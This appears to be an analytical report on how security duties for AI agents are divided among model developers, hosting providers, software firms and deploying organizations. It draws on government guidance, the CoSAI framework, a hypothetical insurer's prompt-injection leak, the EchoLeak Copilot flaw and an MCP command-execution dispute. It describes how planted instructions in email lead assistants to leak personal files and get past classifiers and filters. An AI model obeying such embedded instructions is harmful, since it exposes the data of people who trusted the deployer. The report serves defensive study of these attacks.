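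The advice is not entirely consistent. In their introduction, the agencies say to use agents "only" for low-risk tasks, but their conclusion recommends *beginning* with such tasks, and the deployment section describes how to expand an agent's access and autonomy in stages. They also recommend human approval for high-stakes actions, which would be unnecessary if agents never took such actions. A&O Shearman reports both the restriction and the staged approach, which it summarizes as giving a system more autonomy only as security controls mature. The two can be reconciled if the restriction applies for now and the stages describe what may follow. But the agencies also write that agents already support mission-critical work in infrastructure and defence, so some of their readers had moved beyond low-risk tasks before the guidance appeared.

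An organization that gives an agent sensitive work against the advice of six national agencies cannot easily claim that only its suppliers should have foreseen the danger. But a supplier that markets an agent for sensitive work has a similar problem, because it has encouraged the use that the agencies advise against.

### What deployers owe and what they can demand

The 2024 guidance applies most to organizations that run an outside developer's AI system on their own premises or in a private cloud. When the NSA (2024) announced it, it named owners of national security systems and defence companies as the intended readers.

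Deploying organizations should keep the risk from the AI system, and from their use of it, within what they are willing to tolerate. They should document the threats, the potential impacts and their acceptance of the risk, and identify each party's role and how that party is held accountable for it. The person accountable for the organization's cybersecurity should also be accountable for the AI system. This prevents a business department from installing an AI system as an experiment without the security staff's knowledge. When the organization moves to a new version of a model, it should run a full evaluation before putting the system back into service.

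The NSA and its partners also tell deployers to require the primary developer to provide a *threat model*, an analysis of how an attacker might harm the system. The deployment team can use it to plan defences. Deployers should consider their security requirements when they negotiate contracts. They should prefer external models and data from developers that follow secure by design principles. If part of the supply chain cannot meet their standards, they should make sure they understand and accept the resulting risk.

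In their conclusion, the agencies describe secure by design as a developer taking "an active interest" in security outcomes after the system goes into operation. This is a weaker commitment than the ownership of those outcomes that the 2023 guidelines called for, and the agencies present it as something for customers to look for when they buy.

The December 2025 principles contain a longer list of demands for operators of critical infrastructure, whose equipment increasingly comes with AI built in. These operators should seek the following from their vendors:

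- A contract that obliges the vendor to give explicit details of a product's AI features.
- A software bill of materials, which is a list of the product's components, together with an explanation of where its AI models come from and who hosts them.
- Notice of any sign that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action, in addition to the usual notices about software vulnerabilities.
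- Terms on where operational data goes and whether the vendor may train models on it.
- An answer on whether the product can run on site, without a constant connection to the vendor.
- Agreed conditions for turning AI features on and off, with the operator in control of the switch.

The argument for deployer ownership depends on the operator already having information and control that several of these demands would provide. An operator cannot own the risk if it cannot turn off a feature or does not know that a controller contains a model.

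CISA and its partners also want operators to define roles and responsibilities with the AI manufacturer, the equipment supplier and any integrator or managed service provider, and to write security responsibilities into their cloud contracts. Their final principle, on oversight, opens with the sentence "Ultimately, humans are responsible for functional safety", where functional safety means protecting people and property from physical harm. They do not name a company there, but most of the measures that follow are for owners and operators, who should list every AI component, log its inputs and outputs, and plan for its failure. They add that operators should almost certainly not let language models make safety decisions in such plants.

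A large defence contractor can probably get a threat model from its supplier, but a small insurer that asks a model developer for one may get only a link to a public web page. If the developer refuses, the insurer can do without the product or accept a risk it knows little about.

### What an owner has to understand

In an appendix on preparing to introduce agents, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners advise including only components that the owner "fully understands and accepts the risks of". Those risks include the external effects a component may have and the processes it may trigger. The premise in 2023 was that users typically lack the visibility or expertise to understand such risks. Read literally, the two statements together would keep most organizations from using agents.

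The 2026 clause appears under the heading "Development", so the "owner" may be the company that builds the system rather than the one that buys it. The conflict remains either way, because under the 2023 guidelines a software firm is also a user of any model it builds on. The 2026 clause would allow the firm to include such a model only if it fully understood the risks.

The conflict is milder if the 2023 statement describes what users usually know and the 2026 clause sets out what owners should know before they proceed. An organization that falls short should then wait, learn more or pick an easier task, much as the advice on low-risk work implies. Full understanding is still a very high standard, and even a model's developer would not meet it if it meant understanding everything about how the model behaves. The same agencies warn that complex models can behave in ways that even their creators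 did not foresee, and that unclear chains of decisions can produce unexpected results.

A more workable reading focuses on effects, because an owner can learn what a component is able to reach and trigger without knowing how the model inside it works. The insurer can find out that the look-up tool opens any file and that replies go out without a check. It cannot easily find out how often the model obeys a stranger's instruction, so it depends on its suppliers' tests for that. The warning that providers owe under the 2023 guidelines would supply this information, as would the threat model that the 2024 guidance tells deployers to require. The owner's acceptance of the risk would mean little until the supplier had explained the component and the owner had worked out what it could do in the owner's systems.

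This reading reconciles the two documents as long as both companies meet their duties. Suppose the software firm never mentions planted instructions, and the insurer installs the assistant without asking about them. The firm has broken its duty to inform under the 2023 guidelines, and the insurer has adopted a component whose risks it did not understand, contrary to the 2026 appendix. The agencies do not say which company should bear any resulting loss.

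### Closed models

It may seem unreasonable to hold deploying organizations responsible for dangers in models that most of them cannot inspect.

The usual reply is that the customer can limit what the model can access, just as a company can decide which cabinets a temporary employee's key opens without knowing the employee's intentions. The agencies' advice on operating agents recommends many such limits, including giving an agent credentials only when it needs them, rechecking its permissions for every request, and restricting which programs it may call. An operator can apply these to both closed and open models, if the product allows it.

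This reply is stronger if prompt injection cannot be fully prevented. NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, by David C, compares a language model to a confused deputy, a trusted program that acts for someone with fewer privileges. He argues that programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy but that language models are "inherently confusable", so designers should reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack. The Record quotes his conclusion that prompt injection will remain a residual risk that no product can fully remove. If he is right, a customer with complete access to the model would still need to limit what it could reach, and inspecting it would help less than the objection assumes.

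According to SecurityBrief UK, the NCSC advises organizations to control which internal systems an AI component can access and which actions it can trigger. David C says that a task may be a poor use for a language model if the system's security cannot tolerate the remaining risk. The deploying organization has to make that judgement, because how much risk is tolerable depends on what it stands to lose.

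In their 2025 principles for industrial plant, CISA and its partners recommend that operators send selected data out of the plant's network for the AI system to analyse, instead of letting the system connect inward to collect it. An attacker who takes over the AI system can then corrupt its recommendations but has no standing connection to the machinery. Operators can arrange this without any knowledge of the model.

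Limiting an AI system's access does not remove every risk. An assistant that answers claims has to see some claims, and an attacker can misuse whatever access the task requires. The customer's own controls also cannot protect data it sends to an API provider, so a break-in at the provider could expose that data. A false answer can do harm without any special privileges, for example by telling a policyholder that a deadline has not yet passed. And when a provider changes a hosted model, the customer can carry out the evaluation that the NSA and its partners recommend only if it learns of the change in time. The reply therefore makes the deploying organization responsible for the size of a possible loss, while suppliers remain responsible for the quality of the model and the security of their servers.

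### The insurer's decision to connect the assistant

After the disclosure, someone who takes this view would ask why the insurer let a program that reads mail from strangers sign in to its policy database. Claims files contain addresses, bank details and often medical reports, so answering claims is a sensitive task. If the insurer had followed the agencies' advice, it would not yet have given that task to an agent.

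The insurer could have started with an assistant that sorts incoming mail by type of claim or confirms that a letter has arrived, neither of which requires access to policy records. The attacker's paragraph might then have sent an email to the wrong department. After some months of monitoring, the insurer could have let the assistant see the status of open claims, with bank details and medical reports hidden from its database account. A claims handler could have approved each reply. A successful attack at that stage could have revealed that somebody had a claim in progress, which is still a breach of confidence but a much smaller one.

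How much the insurer should have demanded of the software firm depends on who runs the assistant. If the insurer runs it on its own servers, the 2024 guidance applies, and the insurer should have required a threat model. A competent one would have listed email from strangers as a way for attackers to get in and the look-up tool as a target. If the software firm runs the assistant, the NSA and its partners don't apply their practices to the insurer, because they exclude organizations that use AI systems deployed by others. Many small companies buy AI this way. They can still follow the 2026 advice to operators, which applies no matter whose servers an agent runs on.

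The software firm can also be criticized for writing the unrestricted look-up tool. If the firm described the tool as opening only the relevant file, the case against the insurer is weaker, because the insurer accepted a smaller risk than the one it received. But if the insurer knew that the tool could open every file, or never asked, it made the decision that put all 400,000 files at risk.

Under this view, the policyholder whose file went to the attacker can take her complaint to the insurer, which decided to let the assistant open her file, instead of searching the supply chain for the responsible company. She gave her information to the insurer and has probably never heard of the software firm or the model developer.

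## The case for dividing duties by role or by layer

Supporters of a third view want to divide the work of securing an AI system into tasks and name an owner for each before anything goes wrong, because no single company can do all of it. For example, an insurer may receive a policyholder's complaint but be unable to rewrite the system's look-up tool or retrain its model. The software firm can rewrite the tool, but it does not control which records the insurer keeps or who may read them. Supporters of this view regard such split control as normal for AI systems.

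Proponents of dividing duties worry that companies lose time after an attack if nobody has assigned those duties beforehand. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI, 2026), an industry project, describes the usual dispute after a leak, in which the model provider blames the configuration, the cloud provider blames its customer, and the application team blames the limits of the model, while nobody has clear authority to contain the leak.

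The UK government divides security work by role. It sorts companies into a few types and lists the duties of each. CoSAI divides the work by layer, splitting the system into parts and looking for the owner of each.

### Roles in the UK Code of Practice

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is a voluntary set of 13 principles that builds on the NCSC's 2023 guidelines. Each principle contains numbered provisions, which use "shall" for requirements on anyone who claims to follow the Code and "should" for recommendations.

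The government defines five roles. They have capital letters here because they do not match the five parties described earlier.

| Role | Whom it covers | In the insurer's case |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Anyone who creates or adapts an AI model or system | The model developer and the software firm |
| System Operator | Anyone responsible for deploying a model and system in their own infrastructure, or who does this for others under contract | The insurer, and the software firm if it runs the assistant for the insurer |
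| Data Custodian | Anyone who controls permissions for the data a system needs, or sets the policies for its use | The insurer for claims files, the model developer for training data |
| End-user | Employees and UK consumers who use the system | Claims handlers and customers who write in |
| Affected Entity | People and technologies that a system affects indirectly | The policyholder whose file leaked |

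Several companies can hold the same role. The insurer's chain has two Developers and perhaps three System Operators, since an API provider that hosts another company's model also deploys it for others under contract. The insurer's claims manager therefore can't tell from a duty on "System Operators" which company has to act. Other companies have no role. The government thinks businesses that sell models or components without developing or deploying them are unlikely to be in scope, and refers them to its codes on software and on corporate governance.

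The definition of the last role, Affected Entities, is also odd. The government defines them as individuals and technologies "not directly affected" by AI systems or by decisions based on their output. It presumably meant people who feel the effects without using the system, but a policyholder whose file goes to a stranger is directly affected.

The principles themselves do little to divide the work. The government names both Developers and System Operators as the main audience for 11 of the 13, and adds Data Custodians for three of those. Only the principle on documenting data, models and prompts is for Developers alone. The principle on communicating with End-users has no named audience, although most of its provisions are for System Operators.

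The provisions set out most of the division of duties. For example, System Operators must log system and user actions. Developers must provide security updates where possible, and System Operators must deliver them to End-users. Data Custodians must ensure that a system's use suits the sensitivity of the data "it was trained on". Read literally, that last duty does not cover the insurer's claims files, because the assistant looks them up while it runs and the model was not trained on them.

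### Permissions, warnings and tests

The provision most relevant to the insurer's loss requires Developers and System Operators to ensure that an AI system receives only the permissions on other systems that it needs to function, and that someone has assessed the risk of those permissions. Answering a claim requires one policyholder's file, so a tool that can open any file does not comply. The provision applies to both the software firm and the insurer, so neither can excuse itself by pointing to the other. But it gives the same duty to two companies, which is what supporters of named owners want to avoid.

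Whether it is safer to give both companies a duty than to give it to one depends on how they respond. Suppose a careful review of the tool misses an excessive permission 10% of the time. If both companies review it carefully and independently, they both miss the permission only 1% of the time. If each relies on the other and reviews so hastily that it misses the permission 40% of the time, they both miss it 16% of the time, which is worse than one careful review.

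The government says that when Developers cannot resolve a threat, they shall tell System Operators, who can then include it in their own analysis. System Operators shall in turn tell End-users. For prompt injection, this resembles the duty to warn in the 2023 guidelines, but here the insurer would also have to warn the people who write in. The government recommends describing the risk in detail, and anybody can write to a claims address, so an insurer that fully followed the recommendation would also be informing attackers.

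The provisions on testing divide the work more clearly, but they favour Developers. Developers shall test whatever they release, and System Operators shall test the system before they deploy it, with support from Developers. Developers *should* share their own findings, but they are not required to. They shall also keep a record of their system's design, but again only *should* make it available to System Operators. The UK government's *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025) explains that officials chose "should" for documentation because sharing it could be complicated for some Developers. The insurer must therefore test the assistant, but has no firm right to the information that would tell it what to test for.

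### The consultation and the European standard

The government consulted on a draft between 15 May and 9 August 2024 and received 123 responses, 68% of them from organizations. The draft had four roles: Developers, System Operators, Data Controllers and End-users. Of the 109 respondents who answered the question about these roles, 62% agreed with the approach, 29% disagreed and 8% did not know. Each of the draft's 12 principles had more support, at 83% or higher. The most common comment, both from those who agreed with the roles and from those who disagreed, was that the government should add more roles.

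In response to feedback, officials changed "Data Controller" to "Data Custodian", because the older term has its own meaning in data protection law. They added "Affected Entities" after respondents noted that "End-user" left out consumers who are affected by an AI system but don't use it. They also extended the definition of "Developer" to include anyone who adapts a model or system, to reflect the open-source market.

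The UK government also asked whether the draft gave each role enough detail to improve security. Of 107 respondents, 45% said yes, 32% said no and 23% did not know. The government calls the 45% "a majority", although it is less than half, and cites this support as a reason not to add sub-provisions. Even among those who said yes, the most common comment was that they wanted more detail or guidance.

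That guidance came in a separate document, which the government commissioned from John Sotiropoulos, a security architect at the technology company Kainos. His *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* applies the Code to four kinds of project, including a chatbot that an organization builds on an outside provider's API. One of his examples is a local council whose chatbot handles planning applications. The council is both a Developer and a System Operator, so its own departments divide those roles between them. An insurer that built its own claims assistant would be in the same position.

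The consultation shows what interested organizations thought of the roles before anyone had tried them, so it is not evidence that the division works. The trade body techUK (2024) also reported that most of the members who contributed to its response saw no need for a new national Code.

The roles have since spread beyond the UK. On 8 December 2025, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) adopted *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), which has the same 13 principles. ETSI gave national standards bodies until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse the standard and withdraw any that conflict with it. The definition of a System Operator now also includes whoever is responsible for a system's ongoing maintenance. A software firm that installs the assistant at the insurer and then only maintains it would hold that role.

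ETSI also relates the roles to those in the EU's AI Act. A Developer can be a "provider" under the Act when it puts a system on the market or into service. A System Operator can be a "deployer", and can also become a provider if it changes the system. ETSI says only that the roles can match in these ways, so a company still has to check its legal position separately.

### Five layers and one accountable party

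CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026), which the project's governing board approved on 26 May 2026, starts from the structure of the system. CoSAI reasons that job titles and company structures vary widely, whereas every application depends on a platform and every platform on a model. It describes five layers:

- *AI Business and Usage* covers the rules, legal compliance and staff training around the system. In the insurer's case this layer belongs to the insurer.
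- *AI Information* covers the data that the system uses and the data that employees put into outside AI tools. This is mostly the insurer's too.
- *AI Application* covers the product built around the model, including its connections to other systems. The software firm built it.
- *AI Platform* covers the servers and services on which the model runs. The API provider operates them.
- *AI Model Provider* covers training, testing and documenting the model, which is the model developer's work.

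Each layer passes requirements down to the one below it. If a regulator limits who may see medical reports, the insurer turns that limit into a rule about data, the software firm builds the rule into the product, and the API provider supplies the access controls the product needs.

CoSAI's central rule is that each component should have "exactly one accountable party", though other companies may do or support the work. In its detailed tables, CoSAI assigns a single accountable party to each of 17 components. The application developer, for example, is accountable for connections to data sources. The deploying organization is accountable for managing who may log in, although the platform provider does much of the work.

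Tables of this kind come from project management, where the accountable manager can usually give orders to the people who do the work, which is harder between companies. CoSAI makes the application developer accountable for data connections and the deploying organization responsible for them. The software firm would then answer for work by the insurer's database administrators, whom it can instruct only if a contract allows it.

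CoSAI built the framework on older models with three layers. Microsoft's version divides a platform, an application and a usage layer between a supplier and a customer. CoSAI argues that three-layer models leave nobody in charge of training data, the limits on agents, or AI tools that employees use without permission. It includes among these models a 2023 proposal by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. The alliance's AI Controls Matrix (2025) instead lists more than 200 security controls and assigns ownership of each one separately. A single control, such as encrypting stored data, is easier to assign to one company than a whole layer, but a small insurer would have a very long list to work through.

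### A chatbot that leaks personal data

CoSAI's main example closely resembles the insurer's disclosure. An attacker uses prompt injection to get past the safeguards of a customer-facing chatbot and obtains personal data from a connected database. CoSAI divides the accountability among four parties:

- The model provider answers for the model's susceptibility to prompt injection and for documenting its known weaknesses.
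- The platform provider answers for protections in the infrastructure, such as keeping customers' processes apart, which limit how far the damage spreads.
- The application developer answers for filters, for checks on inputs, and for the access controls that should have kept the chatbot away from the data.
- The deploying organization answers for classifying the data, defining what the chatbot may access, and having procedures for an incident.

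Dividing duties this way replaces one question about fault with four narrower ones, which investigators can work on at the same time. If the platform provider kept its customers' processes apart, it has nothing more to explain, whatever the others did. The model provider cannot avoid responsibility by calling prompt injection a general weakness of language models, because it still has to show that it documented the weakness.

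The division is less clear for access to data, which mattered most in the insurer's case. CoSAI makes the organization accountable for defining what data the chatbot may access and the developer accountable for the controls that enforce those limits. This works if the organization writes the limits down. If the insurer never told the software firm which files were off limits, the firm can argue that it had no rule to enforce, and the insurer can argue that any sensible programmer would know not to let one customer see another's file.

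Accountability for filtering is similarly unclear. In the example, the application developer is accountable for checking inputs. One of CoSAI's detailed tables makes the model provider accountable for "Content Filtering & Moderation", and another makes the application developer accountable for "Application Safety Systems". A filter that looks for planted instructions in email could belong under either heading.

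### More autonomy, different owners

CoSAI also adjusts accountability to how independently an agent works. It adapts its six levels from a standard for self-driving vehicles.

| Level | What the person does | What the agent may do | Who answers for the agent's behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Carries out every action | Provide information | End user or organization |
| L1 | Starts each action | Take single steps | End user or organization |
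| L2 | Reviews and approves plans | Carry out an approved plan | Application developer |
| L3 | Monitors actively | Act within set limits | Application developer |
| L4 | Handles exceptions | Act alone in one domain | Application developer and agent platform provider |
| L5 | Reviews afterwards | Make decisions across domains | Application developer and agent platform provider |

The agent platform provider supplies the software that coordinates an agent's steps and tools. At the two highest levels, the deploying organization remains accountable for setting the agent's boundaries, deciding when the agent must refer a matter to a person, and being able to intervene.

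The shift is fairly intuitive, because a person who starts every action can prevent a bad one, but when nobody is watching, the outcome depends on the limits the developer built. However, CoSAI draws the line in an odd place. It holds the organization accountable at L0 and L1 because a person must initiate or approve every operation. At L2 a person still approves the agent's plans, but CoSAI holds the developer accountable.

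The insurer's assistant answered mail without review, so it was probably an L4 system. If a claims handler had approved each reply, it would have been closer to L2. At both levels CoSAI makes the software firm accountable for the assistant's behaviour. The insurer could therefore remove the claims handler, save the salary, and take on no further accountability for what the assistant does. It would be accountable only for the boundaries it set. This is hard to reconcile with the argument in the 2026 agent guidance that organizations determine the risk through the privileges they grant. The deploying organization also classifies its agents, so the insurer's classification would determine how much its supplier is accountable for.

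CoSAI does assign more work to higher levels. It recommends that organizations test human overrides every quarter at L2 and L3, and test agent shutdown every month or after each deployment at L4 and L5. In an illustrative table of interventions, a safety violation leads to a halt within ten seconds, authorized by an incident commander. That might stop a procurement agent from approving a second false payment, but the assistant would probably have already sent its reply to the attacker.

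### Where the framework breaks its own rule

CoSAI's detailed tables follow the rule of one accountable party, but its overview matrix, which readers are more likely to copy, does not. The matrix combines the five layers with four ways of buying AI: a finished application, a managed platform, a platform for agents, and rented infrastructure. Each of the 20 combinations has one entry for the customer and another for the provider.

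The provider's entry is "Provider-managed" in all 20 combinations. The customer's entry is "Shared" in 11 and "Customer-owned" in seven. CoSAI defines "Customer-owned" as full accountability on the customer's part, with no default controls from the provider, and "Provider-managed" as ownership and operation by the provider. By those definitions, the seven "Customer-owned" combinations each have two full owners. Only the model behind a finished application is clearly the provider's responsibility alone, since the customer's entry there is "N/A".

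The more detailed lists in the appendix suggest that CoSAI meant to divide duties by component within a layer. On rented infrastructure, for example, the customer looks after the operating system, the software that runs the model, the safeguards and the monitoring, while the provider looks after machines, storage and networks. If so, the matrix is badly labelled, but the rule behind it may still be workable, because each component could have one owner. A manager who consults only the matrix would still not learn who owns what.

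Two other exceptions are harder to explain as labelling. In a table of the evidence each layer requires, CoSAI names two accountable parties for the information, application and platform layers. At L4 and L5, it also makes the application developer and the agent platform provider jointly accountable for the agent's behaviour. The agent platform provider is not accountable for any of the 17 components in the detailed tables, so it is unclear what part of the behaviour it would answer for.

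CoSAI's rule suits the parts of a system better than the system's behaviour, which may have more to do with how agents work than with how the rule is drafted. Somebody can own a component such as a look-up tool. But an agent's behaviour results from the model, the coordinating software, the developer's limits and the customer's permissions together, and no single company controls all of these.

CoSAI also suggests giving the framework to a language model as an instruction and having the model draw up an organization's assignments. The sample instruction includes the words "Never leave accountability ambiguous". A model that follows this will name an owner even where CoSAI's own tables conflict, so someone should check the assignments against the tables.

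### Suppliers' interest in the division

Technology companies had a large part in writing the framework. Its contributors and reviewers include people from Cisco, Intel, Meta, Google, Amazon, Anthropic and Dell, and the chairs of the technical committee come from Anthropic and IBM. No bank, hospital or insurer is named. The three main authors are listed without any of these companies' names, and CoSAI notes that the paper may not represent the views of all its members.

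CoSAI lists faster sales, lower support costs and an advantage over competitors among the benefits for vendors. Suppliers also benefit in a less obvious way, because a customer that signs a written division of duties has accepted its own share. A supplier can meet many of its duties by handing over documents. CoSAI expects a model provider to supply at least a description of the model, records of training data, evaluations of bias, the results of simulated attacks, and a bill of materials. These are useful to a customer, and they go further than the UK government's statement that test results "should" be shared. But a provider could supply all of them for a model that obeys planted instructions half the time, because CoSAI does not specify how well a model has to perform.

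The division does not seem especially favorable to suppliers. Suppliers are accountable for ten of the 17 components, and the deploying organization for seven. A group that includes several model providers made model providers accountable for prompt injection, though providers could have called it an unavoidable risk for customers to manage. Customers' representatives might still have asked for more, such as a maximum rate of successful attacks or a deadline for repairs.

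How much suppliers give up by accepting accountability also depends on what happens when they fail. CoSAI writes that the framework "does not define consequences for accountability failures" and leaves those to regulation, contracts and company policy. It expects organizations to write the responsibility tables into their vendor contracts in the first month of a 90-day implementation phase, but a small insurer will rarely have the bargaining power to do so.

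CoSAI claims that clear accountability eliminates finger-pointing during incidents, but it offers no measurements from organizations that have tried its framework. The argument for named owners is still plausible, since a response team with a list of owners knows whom to call. However, the owners may still disagree about whose part is at fault.

### The insurer's assistant, task by task

The table below applies the rule of one owner per task to the hosted version of the assistant, in which the software firm runs the product and sends requests to a model on the API provider's servers. (If the insurer ran a downloaded model itself, it would also take over the API provider's task.)

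| Task | Owner | What the owner needs from others |
|---|---|---|
| Train the model to resist planted instructions and report how often it still obeys them | Model developer | Reports of new attacks from the other three companies |
| Keep different customers' requests apart and log them | API provider | The software firm's requirements for keeping logs |
| Restrict the look-up tool to the claim at hand | Software firm | A reliable way to match an email to a claim, from the insurer |
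| Filter incoming mail and outgoing replies | Software firm | Samples of ordinary claims mail, from the insurer |
| Decide which records the assistant may open and limit its database account | Insurer | An accurate account of what the tool does, from the software firm |
| Choose which replies need approval and have staff approve them | Insurer | An approval step in the product, from the software firm |
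| Lead the response to a leak and inform policyholders | Insurer | Logs from the software firm and the API provider |

Dividing duties assigns responsibility for the disclosure more precisely than either view that puts one party in charge. The software firm failed to restrict the tool, and the insurer failed to limit the database account. Each is responsible for its own failure, even though the other also failed. The model developer's responsibility depends on whether it reported how often its model follows planted instructions. The API provider may have fulfilled all its assigned duties.

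This answer depends on dividing access to data into two tasks. A single task, "control what the assistant can open", would have had two owners, as in the UK government's provision on permissions. Dividing it lets each company own something it can do, but it also creates more handovers, and any of them can fail while both companies believe they have done their part. The software firm might restrict the tool to files that belong to the sender's email address, assuming that the insurer verifies addresses, while the insurer assumes that the firm's product does this. An attacker who forges the policyholder's address would then get her file, even though the tool works as its owner intended.

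## Which party is able to find and fix a flaw

People who hold the provider responsible for security assume that customers can neither see nor repair flaws inside a component, while those who hold the deployer responsible assume that it can limit the damage even when a component fails. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that finding a flaw, repairing it and limiting the damage are separate abilities, and that one company rarely has all three.

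### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers employees' questions from their email, documents and messages. In January 2025 Aim Labs, part of the security firm Aim Security, discovered that an outsider could make Copilot leak a company's confidential data by sending a single email to an employee, who did not have to click on anything. Aim Labs called the flaw EchoLeak, and its number in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities is CVE-2025-32711.

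*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs what followed. Aim Labs reported the flaw privately to Microsoft in January. Microsoft had begun repairs by April and completed them in May with a change on its own servers. On 11 June, Microsoft published an advisory and Aim Labs published its research. SecurityWeek reported that Microsoft rated the flaw critical but told customers they did not need to take any action. Microsoft also said it had no evidence that anyone had used the flaw in a real attack.

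Customers could not have fixed EchoLeak themselves, because Microsoft controlled all three defenses it bypassed: a classifier that looks for planted instructions, a filter on Copilot's answers and a restriction on outside connections. The flaw's entry in a public database, GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711*, has the tag "exclusively-hosted-service", which marks software that runs only on the supplier's servers, so customers have no copy to patch. This also meant that a single change by Microsoft protected every customer, including those with no security staff, and none of them had to install anything.

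The discovery of the Copilot flaw fits the argument for provider responsibility less well, because Aim Labs, an outside firm, had enough expertise to find it despite a limited view of the system. A large bank's security team might have found it too, but an ordinary customer almost certainly would not have, because Copilot gave the employee no sign that any data had left the company.

Microsoft knew of the flaw for about five months before its customers did. Secrecy kept other attackers from learning of it, but it also kept customers from deciding to switch Copilot off while Microsoft worked on the repair. Their only protection was whatever limits they had already set.

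Willison (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, describes a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text and a way to send data out. An attack of this kind needs all three, so blocking any one of them stops it. Customers controlled the first through file permissions, since Copilot could read only what the employee could read, and narrower permissions left less data to steal. They could keep outside email away from Copilot only if Microsoft offered a setting for it, and Reddy and Gujral mention reports that Microsoft added such options with its patches. Blocking the third, the way to send data out, was up to Microsoft.

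Willison also notes that researchers had already seen similar attacks in a dozen products. Microsoft has since published notices of other Copilot flaws that could disclose information, including *CVE-2026-42824* and *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*. In both, Microsoft tells users that it has already fully mitigated the flaw and that they don't need to do anything. Microsoft can evidently fix individual flaws, but similar ones keep appearing.

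"No action" also refers only to the repair. An insurer that kept medical reports where Copilot could read them would still want to know whether anyone had taken them, and would probably need Microsoft's help to find out.

### A dispute over the Model Context Protocol

Microsoft agreed that EchoLeak was a flaw, but in other cases the researcher and the vendor disagree about whether there is anything to fix. Security Boulevard's *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI*, written by someone at a security company, says that AI vendors "almost universally" dismissed the company's reports as outside their responsibility, often by classing an attack as user error. The article does not name the vendors, so readers cannot check their side. A dispute over the Model Context Protocol (MCP) is better documented.

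MCP is an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. Anthropic, a model developer, created it in late 2024 and donated it to the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025. OpenAI, Google and most major AI coding tools have adopted it, according to Tom's Hardware. Programmers usually add MCP to a product with official software kits. These kits can start a tool as a program on the same machine by running a command from the product's settings, without checking what the command is.

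OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* describes this as a critical flaw in the kits. If a product lets outsiders influence those settings, they can run their own commands on its machine. OX estimates that up to 200,000 installations are vulnerable, and its researchers ran commands on six live platforms. OX's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* describes two changes that the researchers proposed to Anthropic. Programmers could list the permitted commands in advance, so that users could choose only from that list. Alternatively, the kit could refuse to run arbitrary commands until a programmer turned on a setting that identified them as dangerous.

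Anthropic declined, and flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report* quotes its reply that running commands is an explicit part of how this function works and that "this design does represent a secure default". According to OX, Anthropic also said that developers who use the kit are responsible for checking input. LangChain, whose toolkit passes the same function on to other programmers, likewise told OX that the application's author must validate input from untrusted sources.

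Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* explains the reasoning. A program that someone has chosen to run already has that person's powers on the machine, so the kit cannot protect the person from it. The policy says that this function "is not a sandbox", meaning an environment that isolates a program from everything else, and that anyone who needs isolation must enforce it. The protocol's maintainers do accept reports of other faults, such as ways around a login. On this reasoning, a setting that names a program to run is as sensitive as the program itself, and a product that lets strangers edit that setting is at fault.

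Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* requires an application that offers one-click installation of local tools to show the user the exact command, warn that it is dangerous and get explicit approval. It also recommends that the application run the tool with minimal privileges. OX's own results give this approach some support. OX lists five AI coding tools as vulnerable, including Anthropic's Claude Code, but an attacker could succeed without any action by the user in only one of them, Windsurf.

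ARMO, another security vendor, points out that the notebook software Jupyter has started programs from its settings in the same way since about 2015, and that nobody has called this a critical vulnerability. The design is therefore conventional, but it could still be unsafe.

The makers of the affected products could protect them, but many had not. Of the ten products OX lists, three had patches, one was marked "Warning" and six were still marked "Reported". OX reported the problem to LangFlow, an application owned by IBM, on 11 January 2026 and received a direct acknowledgement on 18 March. Another product, Flowise, already restricted which commands it would run, but the researchers got past the restriction in one step. If many companies each have to write the same check, some will write it badly and others won't write it. This favours a change in the kits, much as Calabresi's test favours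 fixing a shared flaw once.

OX is probably wrong, however, that a change by Anthropic would have protected millions of users "instantly". Microsoft could repair EchoLeak that way because it runs Copilot on its own servers. Other companies have built the MCP kits into their products, so a new version protects users only after those companies adopt it and release updates. A product's maker can also tell whether a command came from the programmer or from a stranger, which a kit can't detect. A maker that wanted users to add their own tools might turn the dangerous setting on, and would then still have to check the input.

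The proposed setting would at least warn every programmer about to take the risk. It also resembles the 2023 guidelines' advice that providers should leave riskier capabilities off until a user opts in. By that standard, OX has the better argument about the default, even if Anthropic and the maintainers are right that only the application can check each command. Both sides have a stake in the outcome, since OX sells products that detect this pattern and a change to the kits could break software that relies on the current behaviour.

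A deploying organization can act without waiting for them to agree. OX advises organizations to run MCP tools in a sandbox, block public access to them and monitor what they do. If a product has no fixed version, OX recommends keeping user input away from it or disabling it. An organization can take most of these steps itself when it runs the product on its own machines. If a supplier hosts the product, the organization can do little except ask what the supplier has done or stop using the product.

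### Whether developers can remove prompt injection

Prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions embedded in the data it processes, is harder to fix than a faulty filter or an unchecked setting. David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, contrasts it with SQL injection, an older attack in which a database runs an attacker's data as a command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending commands and data to the database separately. Language models have no equivalent separation, so David C thinks developers may never totally mitigate prompt injection.

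He acknowledges that training and marking outside text as data both help, but he advises customers to beware of any product that claims to "stop" the attack. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Both statements are unproven predictions about the current kind of language model.

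Application developers can still prevent many of the consequences of a flaw. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes FIDES, a Microsoft method that controls how information flows through an agent. FIDES uses fixed rules in ordinary software, rather than the model's judgement, to determine what the agent may do with information from an untrusted source.

David C recommends a simple rule of this sort, which he takes from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista. While a model is processing text from someone, it should have only that person's privileges. The insurer's assistant could then open only what the sender had a right to see while it was reading that sender's email. A planted instruction might still influence the model, but it would not give the attacker another policyholder's file.

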